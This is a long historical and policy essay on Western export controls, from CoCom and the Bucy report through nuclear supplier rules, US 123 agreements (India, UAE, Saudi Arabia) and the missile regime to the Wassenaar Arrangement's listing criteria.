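The industrial list grew quickly during the Korean War and shrank soon afterwards. Two political scientists estimated from national lists and interviews that it had 86 embargoed items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 and 118 in July 1958. The number then settled at around 150. These counts are a crude measure of strictness, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of machines, but they are consistent with the disagreement between European governments, which wanted a short list and more trade,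 and Washington, which wanted a longer list.

At first Washington had great leverage. In 1949 it gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. Under a law known as the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

During the Korean War, CoCom members set up a separate China Committee, with stricter rules for China and North Korea than for the Soviet Union. Once the fighting had stopped, the extra restrictions were hard to justify, because the Soviet Union could buy the same goods and pass them on. Britain abandoned them in 1957, other members followed, and the China Committee stopped operating separately. By 1979, West German officials feared that giving China easier terms than the Soviet Union would break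 up CoCom. CoCom survived when China did get easier terms in the 1980s.

In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipes for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO rather than CoCom, where it knew Britain would object. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline was finished about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production. Many European officials suspected that Washington was really protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

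Similar suspicions followed other American decisions. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French company. French officials thought member countries blocked rivals' sales until they could make the same product themselves. American executives thought European and Japanese companies were evading the rules with their governments' help. The Office of Technology Assessment found mostly anecdotal evidence for both complaints, but the distrust still made arguments about strategy harder to settle.

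### The Bucy report

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, to examine which exports mattered most. Its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as computer chips. The result, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report.

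All four groups concluded that the most important thing to control was design and manufacturing know-how, or "the detail of how to do things". A country that buys an advanced product can use it, but a country that learns to make the product can also produce more and apply the skill to developing better ones. The task force thought that taking a finished product apart rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. It also stressed that a government cannot take back know-how it has released.

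The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export. The most serious was design and manufacturing information packaged with detailed instruction. The second was "keystone" equipment, the special machine that completes a production line. A factory that already has all the general-purpose machines it needs may be unable to make the product without it. The third was a product sold with extensive information on operating or maintaining it, because the manuals and training convey some of the design knowledge.

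The task force also ranked 17 channels for transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and technical exchanges with continuing contact. Consulting and engineering documents were in the middle. Product sales without maintenance data, sales literature and trade exhibitions were near the bottom.

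The types of transfer ranked highest were those in which the supplier taught most actively. In an effective transfer, the recipient asks for information, tries it out and returns with more questions when problems arise, often for several years. The legal name of a deal could therefore mislead officials. A "licence" might involve years of training, or just permission to use a patent on something the buyer had already worked out how to make. The task force admitted that its ranking was arbitrary, though the four subcommittees had agreed on it closely.

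Its third main idea was that export controls could only preserve a lead, which would shrink as knowledge spread. When both countries were making small, steady improvements along the same path, the task force thought officials should compare what the buyer would gain immediately with what it would soon learn anyway, and could approve the sale if the gain was small. When the United States had made a "revolutionary" jump based on a new concept, they should refuse to export any of its key elements. Few people understand such an advance at first, so it is easier to protect. A technology that was old in America could still be a revolutionary jump for the country receiving it.

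The task force had little faith in promises about end use. A computer sold for civilian work can also be used to design weapons, and its operators gain skills they can use elsewhere. The seller usually had to check for misuse, and if it found any, it had to report its own customer. The task force wanted officials to judge a product by what it could do, whatever the buyer said it was for.

The Bucy task force proposed to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list and approve most ordinary product sales quickly, in return for tighter control of know-how. It suggested answering 90 percent of licence requests within ten days. Neutral countries would receive only technology that the United States was willing to give communist countries directly. An ally that let a technology leak would receive no more know-how in that field.

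European officials replied that know-how was hard to separate from the product, and some governments had no legal power to control know-how. Industry executives made up much of the task force, and their companies stood to gain from freer product sales. But the plan would also have restricted some of their most lucrative deals, including sales of whole factories.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

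In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress adopted Bucy's three kinds of export almost word for word and told the Pentagon to identify the technologies that fit them. The Pentagon published the first Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980. Congress intended the Commerce Department to add the list to its export control list. It became a reference work instead, with 20 sections and eventually more than 500 data sheets, and officials deciding on exports seldom used it.

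The list drew complaints almost at once. By 1982 the Commerce and State departments and private companies were telling the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it was too vague for daily use. In 1996 the Air Force ordered its staff not to base export decisions on the list, though they could use it as a desk reference.

GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) explains how the list got this way. Volunteer experts wrote it, though some had no time to take part. They had no common understanding of "militarily critical", so most groups relied on their members' own judgement. Pentagon offices then had 30 days to comment, and the program's managers treated silence as agreement. More than a third of the reviewers told GAO they lacked the expertise to check the entries, and a quarter did not review them at all. Nine of the 20 sections had not changed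 since 1996. The list still described some microprocessors as critical at performance levels that Commerce no longer controlled.

The Pentagon doubled the program's budget to $4 million in 2007 and revised every section at least once. In 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and stopped the updates, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). It also took the public version off the internet. Export officials preferred to ask their own experts, but the list still had some users, including the teams that protect American weapons against tampering.

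Bucy had wanted to pick out a few crucial elements so that officials could stop worrying about the rest. But the list did not restrict anything, so its compilers faced no consequences for including too much. The other half of Bucy's plan was to remove ordinary products from the actual control list, but the compilers' list did not make officials do so. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, published in 1987, judged his criteria theoretically sound but not always useful in practice.

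### The foreign availability test

In the 1979 Act, Congress also created a way to remove items from control if the Soviet bloc could get comparable ones elsewhere. GAO found that year that nobody seemed to be responsible for setting a standard for what counted as comparable. A foreign machine might match the American one on paper but be less reliable, or its maker might be able to supply only a few.

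The test barely worked. Commerce took 16 months on average to finish a case, instead of the 90 days envisaged in the Act, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). One unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Commerce struggled to get evidence and was reluctant to publish findings without the Pentagon's agreement. The National Academies concluded that the Pentagon had acquired a veto Congress never meant to give it. They also blamed the law for setting no firm deadline.

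The two departments faced different risks. American companies lost sales if Commerce kept a widely available item under control, while the Pentagon would be blamed if it agreed to release an item that later turned up in a Soviet weapon. Without a deadline, the department that wanted more time usually won.

### Leaving fundamental research open

The debate over know-how soon extended to universities. If teaching was the most effective way to transfer technology, laboratories with foreign students were a concern, and the Bucy report had recommended better control over the training of communist countries' citizens in advanced American laboratories. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem. It found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through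 universities or open scientific communication.

President Ronald Reagan's administration set its policy on controlling fundamental research in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), dated 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must formally classify it and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

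The directive let universities either accept secret work under secrecy rules or do open work and publish it. Agencies could not create a middle category of research that was unclassified but too sensitive to discuss. The *Physics Today* editorial "Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted" welcomed this as a milestone in a debate that had begun with Bucy.

The directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control laws are statutes, so the exception left room for disputes about which research they covered. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned at the time that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole for renewed control. The Pentagon nevertheless reaffirmed the policy in 2008 and 2010, as the Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported.

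### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's most famous failure involved the kind of equipment that had worried Bucy. In 1980 the Soviet Union was looking for machines to cut quieter submarine propellers. A Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, moved on nine axes at once under computer control and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computer controllers and told its government that they were for less capable machines. According to King's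 College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the deal also included propeller-design software, installation by computer specialists and a five-year service agreement. Four smaller machines, falsely described in the paperwork as drilling equipment, followed in 1983 for $10.7 million.

In Bucy's terms, the Soviet Union had bought keystone equipment along with continuing technical help. The sellers had obtained permission by making false statements about how the equipment would be used. Both governments had reviewed the exports but relied on what the companies told them.

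The sales came to light when an employee of a small Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported them to CoCom. Another account credits the Pentagon, which noticed that Soviet submarines were getting quieter. According to The Christian Science Monitor, lawyers hired by Toshiba found that people "at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales.

A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The Japanese government also banned the company's exports to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of $100 million or more. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan strengthened its export law and doubled the number of investigators monitoring sensitive exports.

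Some American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the press, and Congress considered banning all Toshiba imports for at least two years. The Reagan administration preferred to work with Japan and Norway on better controls. The law Congress eventually passed, set out in the U.S. Code, provides for sanctions for later CoCom violations that substantially improve an adversary's submarine warfare, missiles or other critical technologies.

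Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Some accounts said the machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. The Pentagon estimated that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported. Toshiba replied that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the same work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

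Such a wide range of estimates suggests that nobody could isolate the machines' effect. The Leningrad shipyard had installed only two of the first four by December 1983, and the machines could not have quietened any submarine already at sea with its original propeller. A submarine's noise also depends on its machinery and hull. The Soviet navy probably benefited from the machines, since it went to great trouble and expense to get them, but the largest estimates attribute almost every improvement to them.

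### Counting the costs and benefits

The most thorough study of American controls came from the National Academies in 1987. Their panel visited 11 countries, heard classified briefings and got unusual access to the Commerce Department's licence files. Consultants analysed 1,618 applications, and 170 companies answered a survey. Ninety percent of individual licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries, and about two-thirds were for items that members could ship even to China without CoCom's approval. One customs officer abroad reported spending most of their time "chasing after PCs".

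Fifty-two percent of the companies surveyed said they had lost sales in the previous year, mainly because of export controls. Companies have a reason to blame regulation for lost contracts, and the survey concentrated on heavily controlled industries. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls* reports that the panel estimated the annual cost to the United States at $9 billion or more. The panel had set out to count lost sales, lost market share and research that companies could no longer afford. Its estimate dealt mainly with features peculiar to the American system, such as re-export rules, so it reflects the cost of being stricter than the allies more than the cost of CoCom.

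A 1985 Pentagon study was the only major attempt to estimate the benefits of the controls in dollars. Its experts picked 79 cases, mostly refused sales to the Soviet bloc, involving advanced technology that could be copied. They calculated that the Soviet Union would have saved $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year if it had received and exploited the technology, and that NATO would have had to spend a similar amount in response. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 study, points out that the Pentagon had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the items elsewhere or make use of them. The panel asked for the supporting data but did not receive it.

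The benefit comes from a few dozen refusals, while most of the cost comes from trade with friendly countries, so it would be a mistake to subtract one figure from the other. Together the two studies suggest that a much narrower system could have kept most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

Better evidence of the embargo's effect on the Soviet Union came from the Farewell papers, Soviet documents on the effort to acquire Western technology that French intelligence obtained in 1981. About 70 percent of the items that Soviet agencies sought and obtained were under some form of Western control, but the agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it bought illegally. The panel concluded that controls slowed Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped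 them completely.

It is harder to say whether this held back Soviet technology as a whole. In 1987 the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology, and the gap did not seem to be closing. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein, 1987) argued for protecting that lead because NATO depended on superior weapons. But the lead does not prove that the embargo worked, because Soviet industry also had little commercial competition to push it to innovate, and copying old Western machines helped to keep it behind. European and Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that abolishing CoCom would change things, "but not much", because the Soviet Union had little to sell in exchange for Western technology.

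Scholars have disagreed along similar lines. In *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), Gunnar Adler-Karlsson thought the early embargo had done little to slow Soviet growth. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno put more emphasis on leadership of the alliance, arguing that CoCom was stronger when Washington had a coherent policy and followed the rules itself, and that it weakened in the 1970s as American requests for exceptions increased. The figures on exceptions support his account of the 1970s.

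The case that CoCom slowed Soviet technological development is most convincing for a small group of specialized goods, including chipmaking equipment, very fast computers and precise test instruments. Few suppliers made them, and a small number of units could greatly increase a factory's output. The case is weak for personal computers and memory chips, which companies in many countries sold by the million. Allied governments broadly accepted controls on the specialized goods throughout the Cold War. Much of the quarrelling and lost trade came from controls on the mass-market goods and from Washington's attempts to police its allies' re-exports.

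### The core list and the end of CoCom

The fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 led the members to loosen the embargo, which years of allied complaints had failed to achieve. In June 1990 they agreed to remove a large part of the industrial list, and in 1991 they replaced the rest with a shorter "core list" of the technologies they considered most important. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Western governments now wanted to help Russia and its neighbours, and several of these countries were potential partners in controlling exports to others.

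CoCom ended in April 1994, according to the Union of International Associations' *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Strategic Export Controls (CoCom)*. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, kept much of the industrial list but gave no member a veto over another's sales.

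## Rules for supplying nuclear and missile technology, 1953 to today

Since the 1950s, suppliers of civil nuclear technology have generally sold it on condition that inspectors can check how the buyer uses it, and have held back the few parts that matter most for weapons. Their customers were mostly friendly or neutral countries that wanted electricity and medical isotopes, but the same equipment and training could bring a customer closer to building a bomb. CoCom's members, by contrast, wanted to weaken a hostile bloc, so refusing a sale was usually the safe choice.

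### Civil technology in return for inspection

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. His programme became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow civil nuclear cooperation with other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use, was founded in 1957. American officials expected other countries to start exporting reactors and wanted to set the terms first.

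The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this policy into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

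The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but allows them to build plants that can make the material for a bomb. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 5 percent for a typical power reactor and about 90 percent for a bomb, and the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can go back into a reactor or into a weapon. A country can legally build both kinds of plant under inspection, then leave the treaty with three months' notice.

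At first, inspectors mainly checked the material that governments had declared. In the early 1990s they learned that Iraq and North Korea had been doing undeclared weapons work. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors take environmental samples and visit sites with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), 144 states have ratified an Additional Protocol.

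### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group ranks items

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. In 1975 the main supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, which they published in 1978. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and members adopt them by consensus.

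The Nuclear Suppliers Group ranks items by how closely they are tied to nuclear work. Its trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel plants and centrifuges. Exporting any of these items triggers a requirement that the recipient accept IAEA inspection and make promises about physical security, peaceful use and retransfer. In 1992 the members agreed that countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities to receive trigger-list items.

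They added the dual-use list the same year, after discovering how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme. The list covers items such as precise machine tools, high-strength steel and vacuum equipment. Factories worldwide need these goods, so requiring inspection for every sale would be unworkable. Members judge each sale by the buyer and the likely use, and are supposed to refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will be diverted to a weapons programme or an uninspected nuclear plant.

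Enrichment and reprocessing technology gets the strictest treatment. Since 1978 the guidelines have called for restraint in supplying it, and in 2011 members agreed on specific conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that a recipient should have an Additional Protocol in force or, until it does, apply other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's board. This alternative accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants under a regional arrangement and have no Additional Protocol.

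This order broadly matches the Bucy report's advice to guard production know-how most closely, since an enrichment plant can keep producing after a shipment of reactor fuel has run out.

### The missile regime's numerical line

In April 1987 the seven largest Western industrial economies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members. Its Category I covers any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, plus major parts such as complete rocket stages. Members apply a "strong presumption" that they will refuse to export these, whatever the purpose, and they are not supposed to export factories for making them at all. Category II covers less capable systems, components and materials, which members consider case by case.

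The founders chose 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple first-generation nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter strategically in regions such as the Middle East. Officials have to consider what a system could do, because engineers can trade payload for range. A missile advertised as carrying 300 kilograms for 400 kilometres may fall into Category I if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

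Drones fit poorly on both sides of this line. A large reusable drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper can exceed both numbers, which puts it in the same category as a ballistic missile, even though it is slow, fairly easy to shoot down and designed to return to base. The United States sold Reapers to a few close allies and turned down several Middle Eastern governments, some of which bought armed drones from China, a country outside the regime. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone with a range of well over 1,000 kilometres, falls below the Category I line because its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms. Russia, a member of the regime, has fired thousands of drones of this type at Ukraine.

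In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, after failing to persuade all the other members to change the rule. In 2025 it went further and began reviewing sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft. The original numbers still work reasonably well for ballistic missiles carrying nuclear warheads. They are a poor guide to accuracy, cost or how many weapons a buyer can afford, which matter more for drones with conventional explosives.

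### What a 123 agreement requires

Supplier-group rules set a minimum, and the United States adds its own conditions for each partner. An American company cannot export a reactor or its fuel until the two governments have a "123 agreement", which takes its name from a section of the Atomic Energy Act. (Other provisions cover weapons design and naval reactors.) Congress tightened the terms in 1978, after the Indian test. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list nine conditions for a partner without nuclear weapons:

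- IAEA safeguards apply permanently to everything the United States supplies.
- The partner accepts IAEA safeguards on all its other nuclear activities too.
- It uses nothing supplied for explosives or any other military purpose.
- The United States can demand its supplies back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
- The partner needs American consent to pass material or Restricted Data to anyone else.
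- It keeps the material physically secure.
- It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material.
- It needs American approval for where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The same terms cover anything the partner builds with sensitive nuclear technology supplied under the agreement.

Consent rights give the United States a say in how buyers handle nuclear fuel long after a sale. In August 1978, the Energy Department told Congress that Japan wanted to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States and Japan handled such requests one at a time until 1988, when a new agreement gave Japan 30 years of advance consent to send fuel to Europe. A trusted partner can therefore get standing permission for something that others would have to request each time.

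The rights apply only to American material and equipment and any nuclear material produced from them, so a country can still enrich its own uranium in a plant of its own design. The right of return would be hard to exercise against an unwilling government that has a working reactor, and the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates requires the United States to pay fair market value for whatever it takes back.

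Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a 123 agreement. If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president exempts the agreement from a condition, Congress has to vote in favour. This makes a standard agreement much easier to conclude than an exempted one, though Congress did make an exception for India.

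### The exception for India

India had no realistic prospect of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would first have had to give up its nuclear weapons. It tested several more in May 1998. Under the 1992 supplier rule, it could not buy reactors or fuel from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, except through some deals that predated the rule. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to end this isolation.

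India agreed to separate its civil and military plants and put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to keep its moratorium on testing and to sign an Additional Protocol. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which exempted India from some of the usual requirements. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also granted India an exemption on 6 September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had insisted on conditions. The American agreement with India took effect that December.

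Supporters argued that the old rule had failed to disarm India and had only kept its reactors away from inspectors. India was a democracy with a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others, unlike Pakistan, whose leading centrifuge expert, A. Q. Khan, had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Bush administration also wanted India as a counterweight to China and expected American companies to win reactor orders.

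Critics replied that the deal gave India most of the civil benefits of the treaty without its central obligation, after India had used civil imports to make its first bomb. Eight reactors would remain exempt from inspection. Imported fuel for the civil reactors would let India reserve more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. Other suppliers could now ask for exceptions for friendly countries.

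The commercial argument for the Indian exception has held up poorly. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008. One of the main obstacles was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. India did buy uranium from other countries. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they fell under an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. China had already been planning some of that cooperation, so the Indian exception probably did more to make the sales easier to defend than to cause them.

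The effect on weapons is harder to judge. India has not tested since 1998, but it had stopped testing before the deal. Its arsenal has grown, and so has Pakistan's, though Pakistan received no comparable exemption. The clearest gain was a much closer relationship between India and the United States. India also joined the missile regime in 2016, though China has blocked its membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The deal worked if its real purpose was closer relations with India, but as a way to limit nuclear weapons, it secured partial inspection of one country while weakening the rule everywhere.

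### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

A year later the United States got its strictest terms, from the UAE. The UAE had already decided to buy nuclear fuel abroad, and Article 7 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) made that choice legally binding. The UAE may not enrich or reprocess nuclear material on its territory, even with its own equipment. It also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before receiving any American exports. Officials later called these terms the "gold standard".

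Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to Menton (2026) in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. The UAE secured a promise that its terms would be no less favourable than those the United States gave any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East.

Saudi Arabia refused the same terms for more than a decade. It wants to mine uranium and produce its own fuel. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". The Trump administration dropped the two demands that had held up the talks, and energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026.

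| | UAE (2009) | Saudi Arabia (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Forbidden | Possible after a two-year joint study and written agreement; limit of 5 percent, or 20 percent after a second study |
| Reprocessing | Forbidden | No general ban; US consent for material under the agreement |
| Enrichment technology from the US | Forbidden | No commitment to supply it; the governments will discuss it after the study |
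| Extra inspection | Additional Protocol | IAEA inspections at sites that host joint work |
| Choice of supplier | Open | Saudi Arabia agrees to use "qualified suppliers", a list meant to favour American companies |

Enriching uranium to the 20 percent limit takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in a weapon. Officials have described a possible American-run "black box" plant that would keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would keep the technology secure, because regulators and inspectors would need some information about the plant and a future Saudi government could seize it. According to the administration's own assessment for Congress, Saudi Arabia has no comprehensive export control or dual-use regulations, which directly affects its ability to protect the technology.

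The inspection terms are stronger than the basic treaty requirement but cover less than an Additional Protocol. Inspectors can enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They do not appear to have the right to visit suspicious sites elsewhere in the country, which the protocol was created mainly to provide. AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called the provisions satisfactory. They may well be satisfactory for detecting diversion from a declared plant, but detecting a secret programme like Iraq's is a different problem.

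The administration and its allies argue that if the United States refuses, China or Russia will win the business and impose fewer conditions. This is persuasive for reactors, since Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have all been invited to bid, but much less so for enrichment. Menton points out that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to clients, and Russia earns money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds. The United States could have competed for the reactors without opening a path to enrichment, although Saudi Arabia might then have refused to sign.

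Recognition of Israel complicates the deal further. Under President Biden, Saudi Arabia wanted nuclear cooperation, among other things, in return for normal relations with Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*. Trump has reversed this, saying that the nuclear deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not contain this condition.

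On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the US-Saudi nuclear deal. Three Republicans joined most Democrats in supporting the resolution, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The agreement was due to take effect on 14 December, once the two governments had exchanged diplomatic notes. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and the next Congress could still make implementation difficult, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

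Other countries are watching the terms of the Saudi agreement. The UAE could now invoke the American promise to treat it equally, and Washington is negotiating with South Korea over a Korean enrichment programme that would not use American technology. A presidential order of May 2025 calls for at least 20 new civil nuclear agreements by January 2029, so the Saudi text may become a model for them.

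### Does civil nuclear help spread weapons?

Much of this argument depends on the empirical claim that civil nuclear help makes a country more likely to acquire a bomb. Political scientists have tested this claim statistically and reached different conclusions.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It estimated how a country's past agreements changed its chances of starting a weapons programme and of acquiring a bomb in a given year, allowing for factors such as wealth and military disputes. Both were significantly more likely in countries with more agreements, and the effect was strongest in countries that faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, seemed to raise these chances. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a weapons programme cheaper and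 more likely to succeed, so leaders find it more tempting when a threat appears.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig used a narrower definition, counting only "sensitive" help, meaning weapons designs, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or assistance in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Examples include French help to Israel and Chinese help to Pakistan. Kroenig used data on the second half of the twentieth century to model how long countries went without acquiring a bomb. Those that had received sensitive help were significantly more likely to get one, even after allowing for industrial capacity and security threats.

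Christoph Bluth and colleagues, including Kroenig, challenged Fuhrmann's interpretation in an exchange of letters in *International Security* in 2010, but did not present a new study with its own estimate. A central objection was that agreements and weapons programmes could be correlated without one causing the other. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, as Mao's did in the 1950s, so the ambition may lead to the agreements. Critics also objected to treating a training course and a reprocessing plant as similar kinds of help.

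*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) looked at power programmes instead of agreements. It found that countries with power reactors running or under construction were not significantly more or less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. A power programme adds technical skill, but it also attracts attention and makes a country depend on foreign suppliers. For example, when South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, the United States threatened to withhold support for its power reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

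The disagreement comes largely from what each author counted. A country can sign many agreements without building a power reactor, and can build a bomb with a research reactor, as India did. Fuhrmann's measure therefore captures early and varied contact with nuclear science, while Miller's identifies countries with a large civil industry and a lot to lose. Both findings could be right. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so recoding two or three of them can also change a result, and Miller's failure to find a significant effect does not rule out a modest one.

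The evidence is most consistent on enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce bomb material. Kroenig's results support special restraint in supplying those technologies, and neither Miller's argument nor the letters to Fuhrmann give much reason to relax it. This evidence is less useful for judging an American-run plant in Saudi Arabia, because the United States has never supplied a non-nuclear state with enrichment technology, in a black box or otherwise.

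## The Wassenaar lists and the search for a computer threshold, 1991 to 2021

The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where its founders negotiated, began work in 1996, two years after CoCom's embargo against the Soviet bloc ended. It is not directed at any particular country, and Russia was a founding member. It now has more than 40 members.

Under CoCom, one member's objection in Paris could stop another's sale, whereas each Wassenaar member makes its own licensing decisions. In the founding document, reissued with later additions (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2012), members promise to control every item on a common munitions list and a common dual-use list. A member that refuses to sell a listed dual-use item to an outside country reports the refusal to the others, but they can still make the sale. If one of them approves essentially the same deal within three years, it has up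 to 60 days to tell the rest, so the goods may arrive before they hear of it.

A government that refuses a sale can therefore lose it to another member and find out afterwards. But a veto was hardly possible with Russia in the group, because Moscow and Washington could then have blocked each other's exports. Changes to the lists still need unanimity, which made major additions hard to agree on after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members agreed to some changes in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which still names Russia as a member.

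### How members choose what to list

Governments adopted criteria for choosing dual-use items in 1994, while they were still negotiating the new body. The current text is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). An item must be a "major or key" element in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities. Members should then consider four other matters:

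- whether countries outside the group can supply the item
- whether members can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, already controls it, in which case Wassenaar normally leaves it alone.

The criteria do not weight these four factors or specify whether failing one should keep an item off the list. Foreign availability covers only supply from outside the member states. A machine made only in Germany and Japan does not count as available, because both are members and are supposed to control it. China is not a member, so more listed items become available from outside as Chinese industry improves.

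The dual-use list contains two shorter lists, Sensitive and Very Sensitive. Members adopted the criteria for them in 1998 and 2000, and the wording gets stricter from each list to the next.

| List | The item's role | The capability concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use list | "Major or key" element | Military capabilities |
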